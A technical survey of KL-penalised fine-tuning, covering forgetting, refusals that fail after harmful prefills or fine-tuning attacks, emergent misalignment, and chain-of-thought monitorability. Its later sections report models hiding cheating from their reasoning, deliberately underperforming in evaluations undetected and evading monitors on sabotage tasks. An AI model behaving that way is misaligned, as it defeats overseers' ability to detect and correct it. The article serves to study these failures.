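Each of these experiments trained a model on only one task. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence: medical images, shortest paths through a grid, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They suspected that earlier tests had understated forgetting by using old datasets, which the models might have seen in pretraining, so they chose recent datasets on which Qwen3-VL, their starting model, did poorly.

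The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter version. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO, and CPO is the method the researchers propose.

| Training | All tasks, each just after its own training | All tasks, at the end | Path-finding, just after | Path-finding, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 72.8% | 5.7% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 46.1% | 15.3% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 32.7% |
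| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 85.9% | 43.2% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 83.6% | 73.7% |

Under GRPO without a penalty, the model's path-finding score ended below the 20.8% it had before any training. SFT forgot about twice as much on average, but the two aren't directly comparable because the SFT models learned to answer directly while the others reasoned step by step. Reinforcement learning still forgot a great deal. This fits Chen and colleagues' simulation, in which it forgot once the new task was far enough away, but the longer series of tasks could also be responsible.

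Luo and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty on the current task's prompts limits learning without reliably preventing forgetting, but their results are more favourable to the penalty than that. With β at 0.04, the 4-billion-parameter model learned almost as much as it did without the penalty, and its average then fell by 6.5 points instead of 10.9. The evidence against the penalty comes from the 2-billion-parameter model. Its average also fell less with the penalty (6.5 points against 11.6), but it had learned so much less that it finished lower, at 42.3% compared with 44.3% without the penalty. Luo and colleagues didn't report a penalised run for the largest model. They also write that Shenfeld and colleagues partly credit the penalty for reinforcement learning's low forgetting, but the language-model runs in *RL's Razor* had no penalty.

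Their own method, CPO, doesn't need prompts from the earlier tasks. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most (2.5% of all weights in the 4-billion-parameter model) and penalises later changes to them. Adding CPO to GSPO raised final accuracy from 55.9% to 67.3%, while marking the same number of weights at random gave 56.2%. CPO's gain therefore depends on which weights it marks, which is consistent with the finding that the total distance weights move predicts forgetting poorly.

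### Why one skill can still disappear

Suppose forgetting varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 points. If KL divergence predicts it with an R² of 0.71, the predictions are still typically off by 5.4 points. With a correlation of 0.52, they are typically off by 8.5 points. These errors are for an average over several benchmarks, which can obscure a large drop on one of them. If one of six benchmarks falls by 30 points and the other five don't change, the average falls by five.

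Also, no theorem connects divergence on the new task to performance on an old one. Luo and colleagues' bound on forgetting uses the divergence on the *old* task's prompts. To the extent that the correlation holds, it does so because tasks share the network's weights, so a large change on one task tends to come with changes on others. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism and haven't tested whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

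Luo and colleagues found that training can change a model's older abilities unevenly. They tested the 4-billion-parameter model on 11 public benchmarks before and after training on the five tasks. Under GRPO without a penalty, the average score fell from 59.5 to 53.1. The score on a test of mathematics with pictures rose from 56.9 to 65.1, while the score on RealWorldQA, a test of spatial understanding in real scenes, fell from 68.2 to 47.6. CPO raised the average to 64.3, but its RealWorldQA score still fell to 49.4.

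## Do refusals and readable reasoning survive?

A reward for correct mathematics or working code usually doesn't measure refusals or the readability of reasoning. If the training prompts contain no harmful requests, the KL penalty doesn't measure changes in refusals either. It does measure changes in written reasoning, which appears in every training response.

### Refusals that depend on a few opening tokens

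Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this on 330 harmful requests in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), with GPT-4 judging the answers. After they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to summarise dialogues, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Fine-tuning on database queries raised it to 15.4%, and on school mathematics to 3.3%. A Gemma model of the same size stayed below 3% on all three tasks, so the effect depends on the model as well as the data.

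Qi and colleagues traced the weakness to the first few tokens of a response. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though it had no safety training. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that help seldom follows a refusal, so safety training can succeed by changing little except the opening. The KL divergence between the chat and base models, measured along a set of harmful answers, was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

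This protection can fail once an answer has started differently. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content 42% of the time.

The exact target of KL-penalised training would be more robust. Suppose that the reference model, after starting to comply, breaks off and refuses once in a thousand times, and that the reward model scores such a response one point above full compliance. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies the odds of breaking off by 22,000, so it breaks off 96% of the time. Training misses this target because it samples from the policy. Once the policy nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a compliant opening, and Qi and colleagues point out that training then puts almost no penalty on what would follow one. The KL penalty averages over the same samples, so it has almost no effect there either. SFT doesn't cover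 these cases, because people who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues created such examples artificially. They fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, many of which began with part of a harmful answer, and mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers. The rate of harmful continuations after five tokens of a harmful answer fell from 42% to 3%, while the win rate on a general test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The new model also lost less of its safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data, but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

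Developers have changed their safety training since Llama 2 came out in 2023. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass refusals) much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. That comparison concerns prompts, and the overview gives no figure for how well Astra's refusals would survive further fine-tuning.

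### Protecting the opening tokens

If the opening tokens matter most, a penalty can hold them more tightly than the rest. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual SFT loss with one that has a separate strength, b, at each position. As training makes a token more likely than it was under the original chat model, the new loss shrinks further updates on that token by the factor

2σ(−b × log(new probability / old probability)).

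The factor starts at 1. Qi and colleagues set b to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. When a token has become 7.4 times as likely (2 nats), the factor is 0.04 at b = 2 and 0.90 at b = 0.1, so learning almost stops for those four tokens but continues for later ones. They show that the loss, though not itself a KL penalty, also follows from a KL-penalised objective with a different coefficient at each position.

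The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat on the three harmless tasks. The task scores measure overlap with reference answers for summaries and queries, and accuracy for mathematics.

| Task | Harmful answers, standard SFT | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, standard SFT | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
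| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint barely hurt performance on the first two tasks. In mathematics, where the model started at 25.5, it reduced the improvement by about a quarter, and the rise in harmful answers it prevented was small anyway. The constraint was more useful against data designed to remove refusals. Across three such attacks on the Llama and Gemma models, the rate of harmful answers reached 80% to 91% under standard SFT and 2% to 11% under the constrained loss.

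*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects tokens by identity instead of position. It compares the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its base version give each vocabulary token on harmful questions, and selects the 50 tokens with the largest gaps. Both approaches rely on refusals keeping a recognisable form. A model that declines in varied language, or partway through an answer, would need a different constraint.

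### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can do broader damage than lowering the refusal rate. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including everyday requests for advice. They called this emergent misalignment.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B separately on four sets of 5,400 subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. The penalty had a coefficient of 0.1, used the original instruction-tuned model as its reference, and was applied only on the training data. They then gave each model 24 open-ended questions on other subjects and used GPT-4o-mini to identify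 answers that were misaligned but still coherent.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers with the penalty and with the method that Kaczér and colleagues prefer, which mixes in 5% extra harmless examples. They choose examples, excluding refusals, that are much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the original model.

| Training data | Other subjects, no defence | Other subjects, KL | Other subjects, extra data | Same subject, no defence | Same subject, KL | Same subject, extra data |
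|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty cut misaligned answers on other subjects by 90% to 92%, although it was never computed on those subjects. On the subject of the training data, it cut them by only 31% to 62%. Kaczér and colleagues consider this second reduction a drawback, because they want a defence that lets customers train a model on a narrow behaviour without harming its other behaviour. Each figure comes from a single run, but a 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

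A penalty on the training prompts is the same for a model that has become harmful on one subject and one that has become harmful in general, if both give the same answers to those prompts. The penalty probably worked by limiting how much of the harmful behaviour the model learned, which would make the protection temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread again after only a little training without the penalty.

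They also measured how much the defence hurts performance on legitimate tasks. One task was a set of algebra problems in which the usual symbols swap meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. Another used questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The last row shows reinforcement learning on a smaller Qwen model, and the others show SFT.

| Task | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
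|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, usual meanings | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Algebra, exchanged meanings (three levels) | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% |
| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

With the penalty, the model learned nothing about the exchanged symbols in the algebra task, where the right answer contradicts what the reference model confidently predicts. It learned the Faroese task slightly better with the penalty than without it. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often real tasks would resemble the algebra task.

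The objective they describe doesn't obviously explain a score of zero. Suppose the training data always give the same token as the answer, and the reference model gives that token a probability of one in a million. With a coefficient of 0.1 on the reverse KL, the combined loss is lowest when the fine-tuned model gives the token a probability of about 69%. With forward KL, the figure would be 91%. The failure may therefore come from slow learning or from how the code scales the two terms, and a longer run or a smaller coefficient might avoid it.

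### Refusals that withstand later training

All the fine-tuning defences above depend on whoever does the fine-tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the original safety training so that its effects survive ordinary fine-tuning later. FRPO (Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization) maximises the lowest average reward among all models within a fixed KL divergence of the policy. It keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

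The worst model has a simple formula:

worst(y) = policy(y) exp(−r(y)/λ) / Z

This is the target formula with the sign of the reward reversed and λ in place of β. The larger the permitted divergence, the smaller λ becomes. Putting the formula back into the objective, and treating λ as a setting to choose, replaces the average reward with

−λ log(average of exp(−r/λ)),

where the average is over the policy's own responses. When λ is very large, this is the ordinary average reward again. When λ is small, the lowest-scoring responses dominate it.

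Suppose a policy refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. At λ = 0.2, the worst nearby model multiplies the odds of compliance by exp(5), or 148, and so complies 60% of the time. Its divergence from the policy is 2.1 nats. If safety training first lowers the policy's compliance rate from 1% to 0.01%, the worst model at the same λ complies only 1.5% of the time. The training raises the ordinary average reward only from 0.99 to 0.9999, but it raises the robust objective from 0.82 to 0.997.

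Sabbaghi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either FRPO or GRPO. The two methods reached similar safety scores. After further fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics, the FRPO models refused more of the harmful requests than the GRPO models did. Mistral reached 56.2% in mathematics after FRPO and 55.5% after GRPO, so the FRPO models hadn't kept their refusals simply by learning less from the new data. FRPO also kept more safety across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and other settings. However, it only slowed the loss, and Mistral's safety still fell considerably during the mathematics training.

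FRPO also helped preserve mathematical skill. The researchers trained a Qwen model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with FRPO, and both versions scored about 73%. After fine-tuning on programming, the GRPO version fell to 42.3% in mathematics and the best FRPO version to 64.5%, with almost identical programming scores. The choice of λ matters, because the best value was 2 in this experiment but 0.2 for safety, and mathematics scores varied unevenly between settings.

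They suggest choosing λ by dividing the standard deviation of the reward by √(2 × permitted divergence). For the safety reward, a standard deviation of 0.07 and divergences of 0.02 to 0.3 nats give values of λ from 0.35 down to 0.09, a range that includes the best value found. But those divergences are per token, and the theory limits the divergence of whole responses. A 100-token response at 0.3 nats per token has diverged by 30 nats, which gives a λ of 0.009. The agreement is weaker support for the theory than it appears, although the experimental results don't depend on it.

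FRPO found more durable solutions when the researchers lowered β during safety training, which let the policy move further from its reference. A penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference at one stage can therefore make the behaviour learned at that stage easier to lose in the next.

### What a check on the answer leaves free

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before answering. When only the answer is rewarded, the KL penalty is the only term in the objective that preserves the original ratio of clear to garbled chains of thought leading to the same answer.

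Unreadable reasoning can still become more common under the penalty if it succeeds more often. With a reward of 1 or 0, the target can multiply the odds of a style of reasoning by at most its success rate divided by that of the alternative. Suppose 1% of the reference model's reasoning on some problem mixes two languages. If mixed reasoning succeeds 60% of the time and ordinary reasoning 50%, the mixed share rises to at most 1.2%. On a very hard problem, where the rates might be 50% and 1%, it could rise to a third. So if a rare style becomes dominant on problems of moderate difficulty, either the trained model differs from the target or the reward includes something besides correctness.

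A reward that favours short responses could make reasoning harder to read, because it also favours dropping words that a reader needs. A commenter on *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* noticed that an OpenAI model's reasoning often left out words such as "the" and "is". One passage read "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." The commenter suspected that the model had learned to save space. The text is still mostly understandable, and one passage doesn't establish the cause.

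The KL penalty discourages such changes, more strongly when β is larger. If the reference model would switch languages at a certain point once in 1,000 times, always switching there adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence. Continuing in the new language then adds little, because the reference model also tends to continue in the language of the preceding text. At β = 0.1, the switch subtracts 0.69 from the objective, which is most of the reward for a correct answer. At β = 0.001, it subtracts only 0.0069, which a gain of 0.7 percentage points in accuracy would offset.

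### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case of mixed-language reasoning arose with a penalty of about this strength. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it had trained from a base model using only reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for following a format. The model reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek reports using a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to limit total drift. The first reference was also a base model, which had not been trained to explain its reasoning clearly.

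For the later R1 model, DeepSeek began with SFT on readable examples of reasoning. It also added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered performance but kept it for readability.

SFT on long chains of thought before reinforcement learning has since become common practice, according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). This training gives any later KL penalty a reference model whose reasoning is more readable. The language reward is narrower, since a chain of thought written entirely in English can still be incoherent. DeepSeek changed several things between the two models, so comparing them doesn't show how much a stronger penalty alone would have achieved.

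### Readable reasoning may not be faithful

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Readable reasoning can be unfaithful. For example, a model could settle on an answer immediately and then write a textbook derivation that had no influence on it.

Keeping a policy close to a reference model trained on human writing helps keep its text readable, because garbled text has a low probability under the reference model and a policy that writes it accumulates a large divergence. Faithfulness depends on how the text relates to the computation behind it, which the KL divergence doesn't measure. If the reference model's explanations leave out what influenced its answers, a policy with zero divergence will do the same.

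Leaving something out of the reasoning can also add very little to the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model admits to cheating in its reasoning half the time when it cheats on a programming test. If one policy never admits to cheating and another cheats just as often but admits it half the time, the first policy's KL divergence from the reference model is higher by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At β = 0.1, this lowers the objective by at most 0.07, and the rest of the reasoning can still be clear.

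One test of faithfulness is to edit a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. The policy would give the same result as the reference model if the two matched after every possible text. The KL penalty doesn't ensure this, because it averages over text that the policy generates, which may include nothing like the edited version. For the same reason, the penalty doesn't protect refusals after an unusual opening.

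### Falling monitorability

Oversight depends most on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor, usually another model, can detect mistakes or misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Readability helps, but a monitor can't detect a problem from a chain of thought that omits the relevant facts, however fluent it is.

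In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measured monitorability with three kinds of test. The first changes something in the prompt and checks whether the reasoning reveals the effect of that change. The second checks whether the reasoning shows how the model solved a task, and the third checks whether it reveals some property of the output. Across two of OpenAI's large training runs, they found no material overall decline during reinforcement learning. However, on some tasks that the models could solve with less reasoning, the chains of thought got shorter and monitorability fell. An average over tasks can hide this kind of loss, just as an average KL divergence can hide a change on a few prompts.

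In September 2026, OpenAI reported a clearer decline. Its safety overview says GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, better able to control its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the longer, more technical system card as describing a "substantial decrease" across most output lengths.

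OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol overall to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. The decline is therefore mainly that the reasoning reveals less, and a penalty for unusual wording would do little to prevent that.

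OpenAI's overview doesn't name a cause or mention a KL penalty, so it offers no evidence on whether a stronger penalty would have helped. Forkast, a news site, links the less legible reasoning to an architecture called recurrent depth, in which more of the computation takes place inside the network. If Forkast is right, some of the reasoning may have moved out of the text, where a penalty on text doesn't apply.

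### Should the reward see the reasoning?

Developers could reward clear or honest reasoning directly, but a grader that reads the chain of thought can also teach a model to hide things. If reasoning that mentions cheating lowers the reward, the model can respond by cheating less or by mentioning it less, and mentioning it less may be easier to learn. DeepSeek's language reward carries less of this risk because it counts words in the target language and ignores their content.

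OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the evidence that developers should document before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's own training hasn't always followed this recommendation. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training for recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

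Keeping graders away from the reasoning removes one incentive to conceal, but the reward then doesn't measure whether the chain of thought is becoming less readable or less informative. Developers have to measure that separately. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

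## Is the penalty in the code the penalty in the formula?

The calculations so far assume that training follows the gradient of reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence. Much training software follows a different gradient. One common implementation pulls the policy as a forward KL penalty would, and another only adds noise to the gradient. Two codebases with the same β can therefore preserve different things from the base model.

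### Estimating the divergence from samples

An exact KL divergence between two language models would require a sum over every possible response. Training code instead takes the responses that the policy has just written and compares the two models' probabilities for each token. Let r be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's (in this section r is this ratio, not the reward). Practitioners use three estimates, which the researcher John Schulman described in an informal note:

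K1 = −log r

K2 = ½ (log r)²

K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 applies the definition of KL divergence to one sample. It is right on average but noisy, and is negative whenever the policy has made the sampled token less likely. K3 adds r − 1, which averages zero over the policy's samples because the reference model's probabilities sum to one. K3 therefore has the same average as K1, but it is never negative and usually varies less. K2 is a good approximation only when the two models are close. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used K1 for InstructGPT, and DeepSeek used K3 in DeepSeekMath, the 2024 work that introduced GRPO.

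In the earlier example, the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The ratio r is 0.56 for A and 5 for B. The last column of the table shows the average gradient with respect to A's log-odds when code adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it.

| Penalty | Value on A | Value on B | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
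| K1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| K3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Exact reverse KL | | | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Exact forward KL | | | 0.51 | 0.40 |

K1 and K3 both have the right value and the wrong gradient. K2 has the wrong value and the right gradient.

### Why the gradients differ

Changing the policy changes the estimate for each sample, and it also changes how often each sample appears. For any estimate f, averaged over the policy π,

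gradient of the average of f = average of ∇f + average of (f × ∇log π).

When f is part of the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first term, because it can't differentiate through sampling. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the result for each estimate, using the fact that ∇log π averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to one.

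- For K1, ∇f is simply ∇log π, so the average gradient is zero. The penalty has no systematic effect at any β.
- For K2, ∇f is log(π/reference) × ∇log π. This is also the second term for K1. Because K1's first term is zero, it equals the whole gradient of the reverse KL.
- For K3, ∇f is (1 − r) × ∇log π. The 1 contributes nothing on average. Multiplying r by the policy's probability leaves the reference model's probability, so the rest is the average of −∇log π over the reference model's samples, which is the gradient of the forward KL.

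GRPO adds K3 to the loss, so its logs show an estimate of the reverse KL while its updates follow the forward KL. In Tang and Munos's simulations with 100 possible answers, training with K3 converged to the optimum for a forward KL penalty, which leaves more of a penalised behaviour in place than the optimum for a reverse KL penalty.

That protection is weaker for language models than the formula suggests. The code computes the forward KL one token at a time, within text the policy wrote, so it can preserve a next word that the policy has made unlikely, but not what the reference model would have written after an opening the policy no longer uses. The gradient also depends on rare samples. In the example, B appears in one sample out of ten but supplies nine-tenths of the gradient. If the policy's probability of B fell to one in a million, r would be 500,000, and a run with a few samples per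 prompt would almost never draw B.

Token-level losses also leave out a token's effect on what follows. Suppose an opening phrase adds 0.1 nats to the penalty by itself but leads into text that adds another 5. The gradient for the whole response attributes all 5.1 nats to the opening, while a loss that differentiates each token's penalty separately attributes only 0.1.

Tang and Munos tested how much this matters in practice. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics with β at 0.001, the K2 and K3 gradients gave about the same reward at any given divergence. They suspect that forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the policy has moved so little. The choice mattered much more when they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. K3 in the loss lowered the reverse KL only slightly, while the correct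 gradient for whole responses lowered it fastest.

### Subtracting the estimate from the reward

The older method, used for InstructGPT, subtracts the estimate from the reward and treats it as a fixed number. Training then follows only the second term of the gradient. For K1, that term is the full reverse KL gradient, so the code matches the formula.

For K3, the result is the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient, which is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 in the example. The negative sign means that the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. K3 is largest on B, which the policy already produces less often than the reference model does, so subtracting K3 from the reward makes the policy produce B even less. Subtracting K1 instead raises the reward for B, because K1 is −1.61 there.

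Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with five responses per prompt and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The reference was the model each run started from.

| Estimate | Position | Gradient it follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
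| K1 | Loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Reverse minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 | Loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. When Qwen's training stayed stable, its accuracy was close to that of a run without a penalty, as expected from the zero average. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports similar trouble in language models that don't generate text strictly left to right. With K1 as a loss, the estimated divergence fell far below zero and the gradients grew out of control, while training with K2 stayed stable.

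Shah and colleagues found that, of the two stable options, K1 in the reward gave better results than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with K1 were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the sciences.

Shah and colleagues conclude that K1 in the reward should be the default. The evidence on accuracy supports this, but an equal β may not mean an equally strong penalty. In the two-response example, the forward KL gradient is twice the reverse one, and lower values of β raised accuracy under both methods, so part of K1's advantage could come from a weaker penalty. They also found that K3 in the loss kept the forward KL from the reference model lower and the policy's entropy (the spread of its probabilities) higher. A developer who wants to preserve a range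 of answers might reasonably prefer K3 in the loss. The researchers say the KL and entropy measurements don't explain the difference in accuracy.

### When the samples are old

Developers often generate a large batch of responses and then update the policy on it several times. After the first update, the samples come from an older policy, and none of the four combinations gives the right gradient for whole responses. Even so, Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each stabilised training on delayed samples, which was unstable without a penalty.

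*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction that keeps K3 in the loss but multiplies it by the ratio of the current policy's probability for the token to the older policy's. This ratio also depends on the current policy, so differentiating the product gives both terms of the gradient. In the two-response example, the terms are 0.40 and −0.20, which add up to the correct 0.20.

The correction greatly reduces the pull towards neglected tokens. If a sampled token is 1,000 times as likely under the reference model as under the policy, ordinary K3 multiplies its gradient by 999, while the corrected version multiplies it by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Any one neglected token is unlikely to be sampled, but a batch of millions of tokens will contain some. DeepSeek made the change because the large multipliers produced noisy updates that lowered the quality of later samples. The corrected penalty is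 closer to the formula and more stable, but it gives up the forward KL's stronger protection of rare tokens.

### How the code scales the penalty

GRPO also divides each response's reward term and penalty by the number of tokens in the response, so a nat of divergence in a 4,000-token response counts a quarter as much as one in a 1,000-token response. The balance between reward and penalty within a single response stays the same.

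Many versions of GRPO then divide the rewards, but not the penalty, by the standard deviation of the rewards within the group of responses to a prompt. If eight of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers grows from 1 to 2. If only one is correct, the gap grows to 4.1. Since only the reward divided by β matters, the penalty is effectively about half as strong on the harder problem. DeepSeek-V3.2's version subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

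β itself may change during training. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, gives the rule that Ziegler and colleagues used to reach a target divergence:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

β changes by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The rule makes the result much less sensitive to the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward leads β to double as well. The measured KL is still an average over prompts, so holding it steady doesn't stop the policy from drifting on some of them. Lambert says that developers have since returned to a small fixed β, or to none.

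All of these settings are harder to choose when the reference model is narrow, such as one trained by SFT on a few very similar examples. Suppose the reference gives some phrasing a probability of one in a million, and the policy uses it 1% of the time. The true divergence is about 0.08 nats. In a group of 16 samples, K1 averages −0.01 if the phrasing is absent, which happens 85% of the time, and about 0.57 if it appears once. If the reference had used the phrasing once in a thousand responses, a single appearance would give an average of only 0.13. As the reference gets narrower, more of the penalty comes from occasional large values, and if β is low enough for training to tolerate them, the penalty may do little the rest of the time.

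### Resetting the reference

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy. In theory this works like lowering β, so ten rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as a single run at β = 0.1.

Small steps add up in the hedging example. With β at 1, a single run barely lowers the share of hedged answers from 60%.

| Rounds completed | Hedged answers | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the first reference (nats) |
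|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.003 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 2.7% | 0.0006 | 0.78 |

The logged divergence never exceeds 0.005 nats, and its sum over all 20 rounds is only about 0.06. Neither figure measures how far the policy has moved from where it started, because KL divergences from separate rounds don't add up to the total divergence.

NVIDIA used resets in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes eight successive training runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The company found that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and limited how much the policy could improve, so it reset the reference and the optimiser's stored state when validation scores fell or stopped rising. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp drop. The validation set covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and a logic puzzle, so losing some other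 property, such as refusals, would not have affected when NVIDIA reset the reference.

K3 may explain how the penalty could dominate even though NVIDIA's β was only 0.0001. A single sampled token with a ratio of one million would add about 100 to the penalty, even after multiplying by β.

Other methods move the reference continuously. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy's past weights. It also estimates the KL more precisely, by calculating it exactly for the most likely tokens and sampling only the rest. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes GRPO runs that penalise divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch. Those runs trained models from scratch, so there was no earlier model to preserve and the penalty only stabilised learning. Without it, GRPO's error rose during training when the reward came only at the end. A report that a model "used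 a KL penalty" could mean this kind, which doesn't hold the model near its base version.

### Who still uses the penalty

DeepSeek's original GRPO kept a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. DAPO, a widely copied variant from 2025, removed it. Shah and colleagues summarise the reasons: removing the penalty lets the model explore freely and saves the memory that the reference model takes up. NVIDIA replied that this argument applies to base models that have not been through SFT. Its own starting model already wrote coherent reasoning, and the company found that even a very small penalty helped keep training stable and outputs varied.

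By the end of 2025, some projects had dropped the penalty when training on rewards computed by fixed rules. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among them. DeepSeek kept the penalty for V3.2 but varied its strength by subject, because a weak penalty or none could give better results in mathematics. It also trained the model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, to avoid the forgetting that comes with successive stages.

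The newest open-weight recipes have moved further from the KL penalty. According to Lambert, GLM-5 (2026) removes it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the Kimi team as an example of keeping the penalty for stability, so the two accounts may concern different models. Lambert and his collaborators tested a small penalty in TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero.

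Lambert attributes the shift partly to verifiable rewards, which are much harder to overoptimise than reward models, and partly to tool use. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and by then the policy being trained can differ noticeably from the copy that generated the text. Small numerical differences between the generation and training software widen the gap. In TMax, instability increased in tasks with more than ten turns and was absent in those with fewer than five.

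Developers now handle this by excluding tokens or whole responses from an update when the two copies disagree too much about them. DeepSeek-V3.2 excludes low-scoring responses whose average divergence exceeds a threshold. These rules limit how far the policy moves from its recent versions, but like repeated resets, they don't limit its total distance from the base model.

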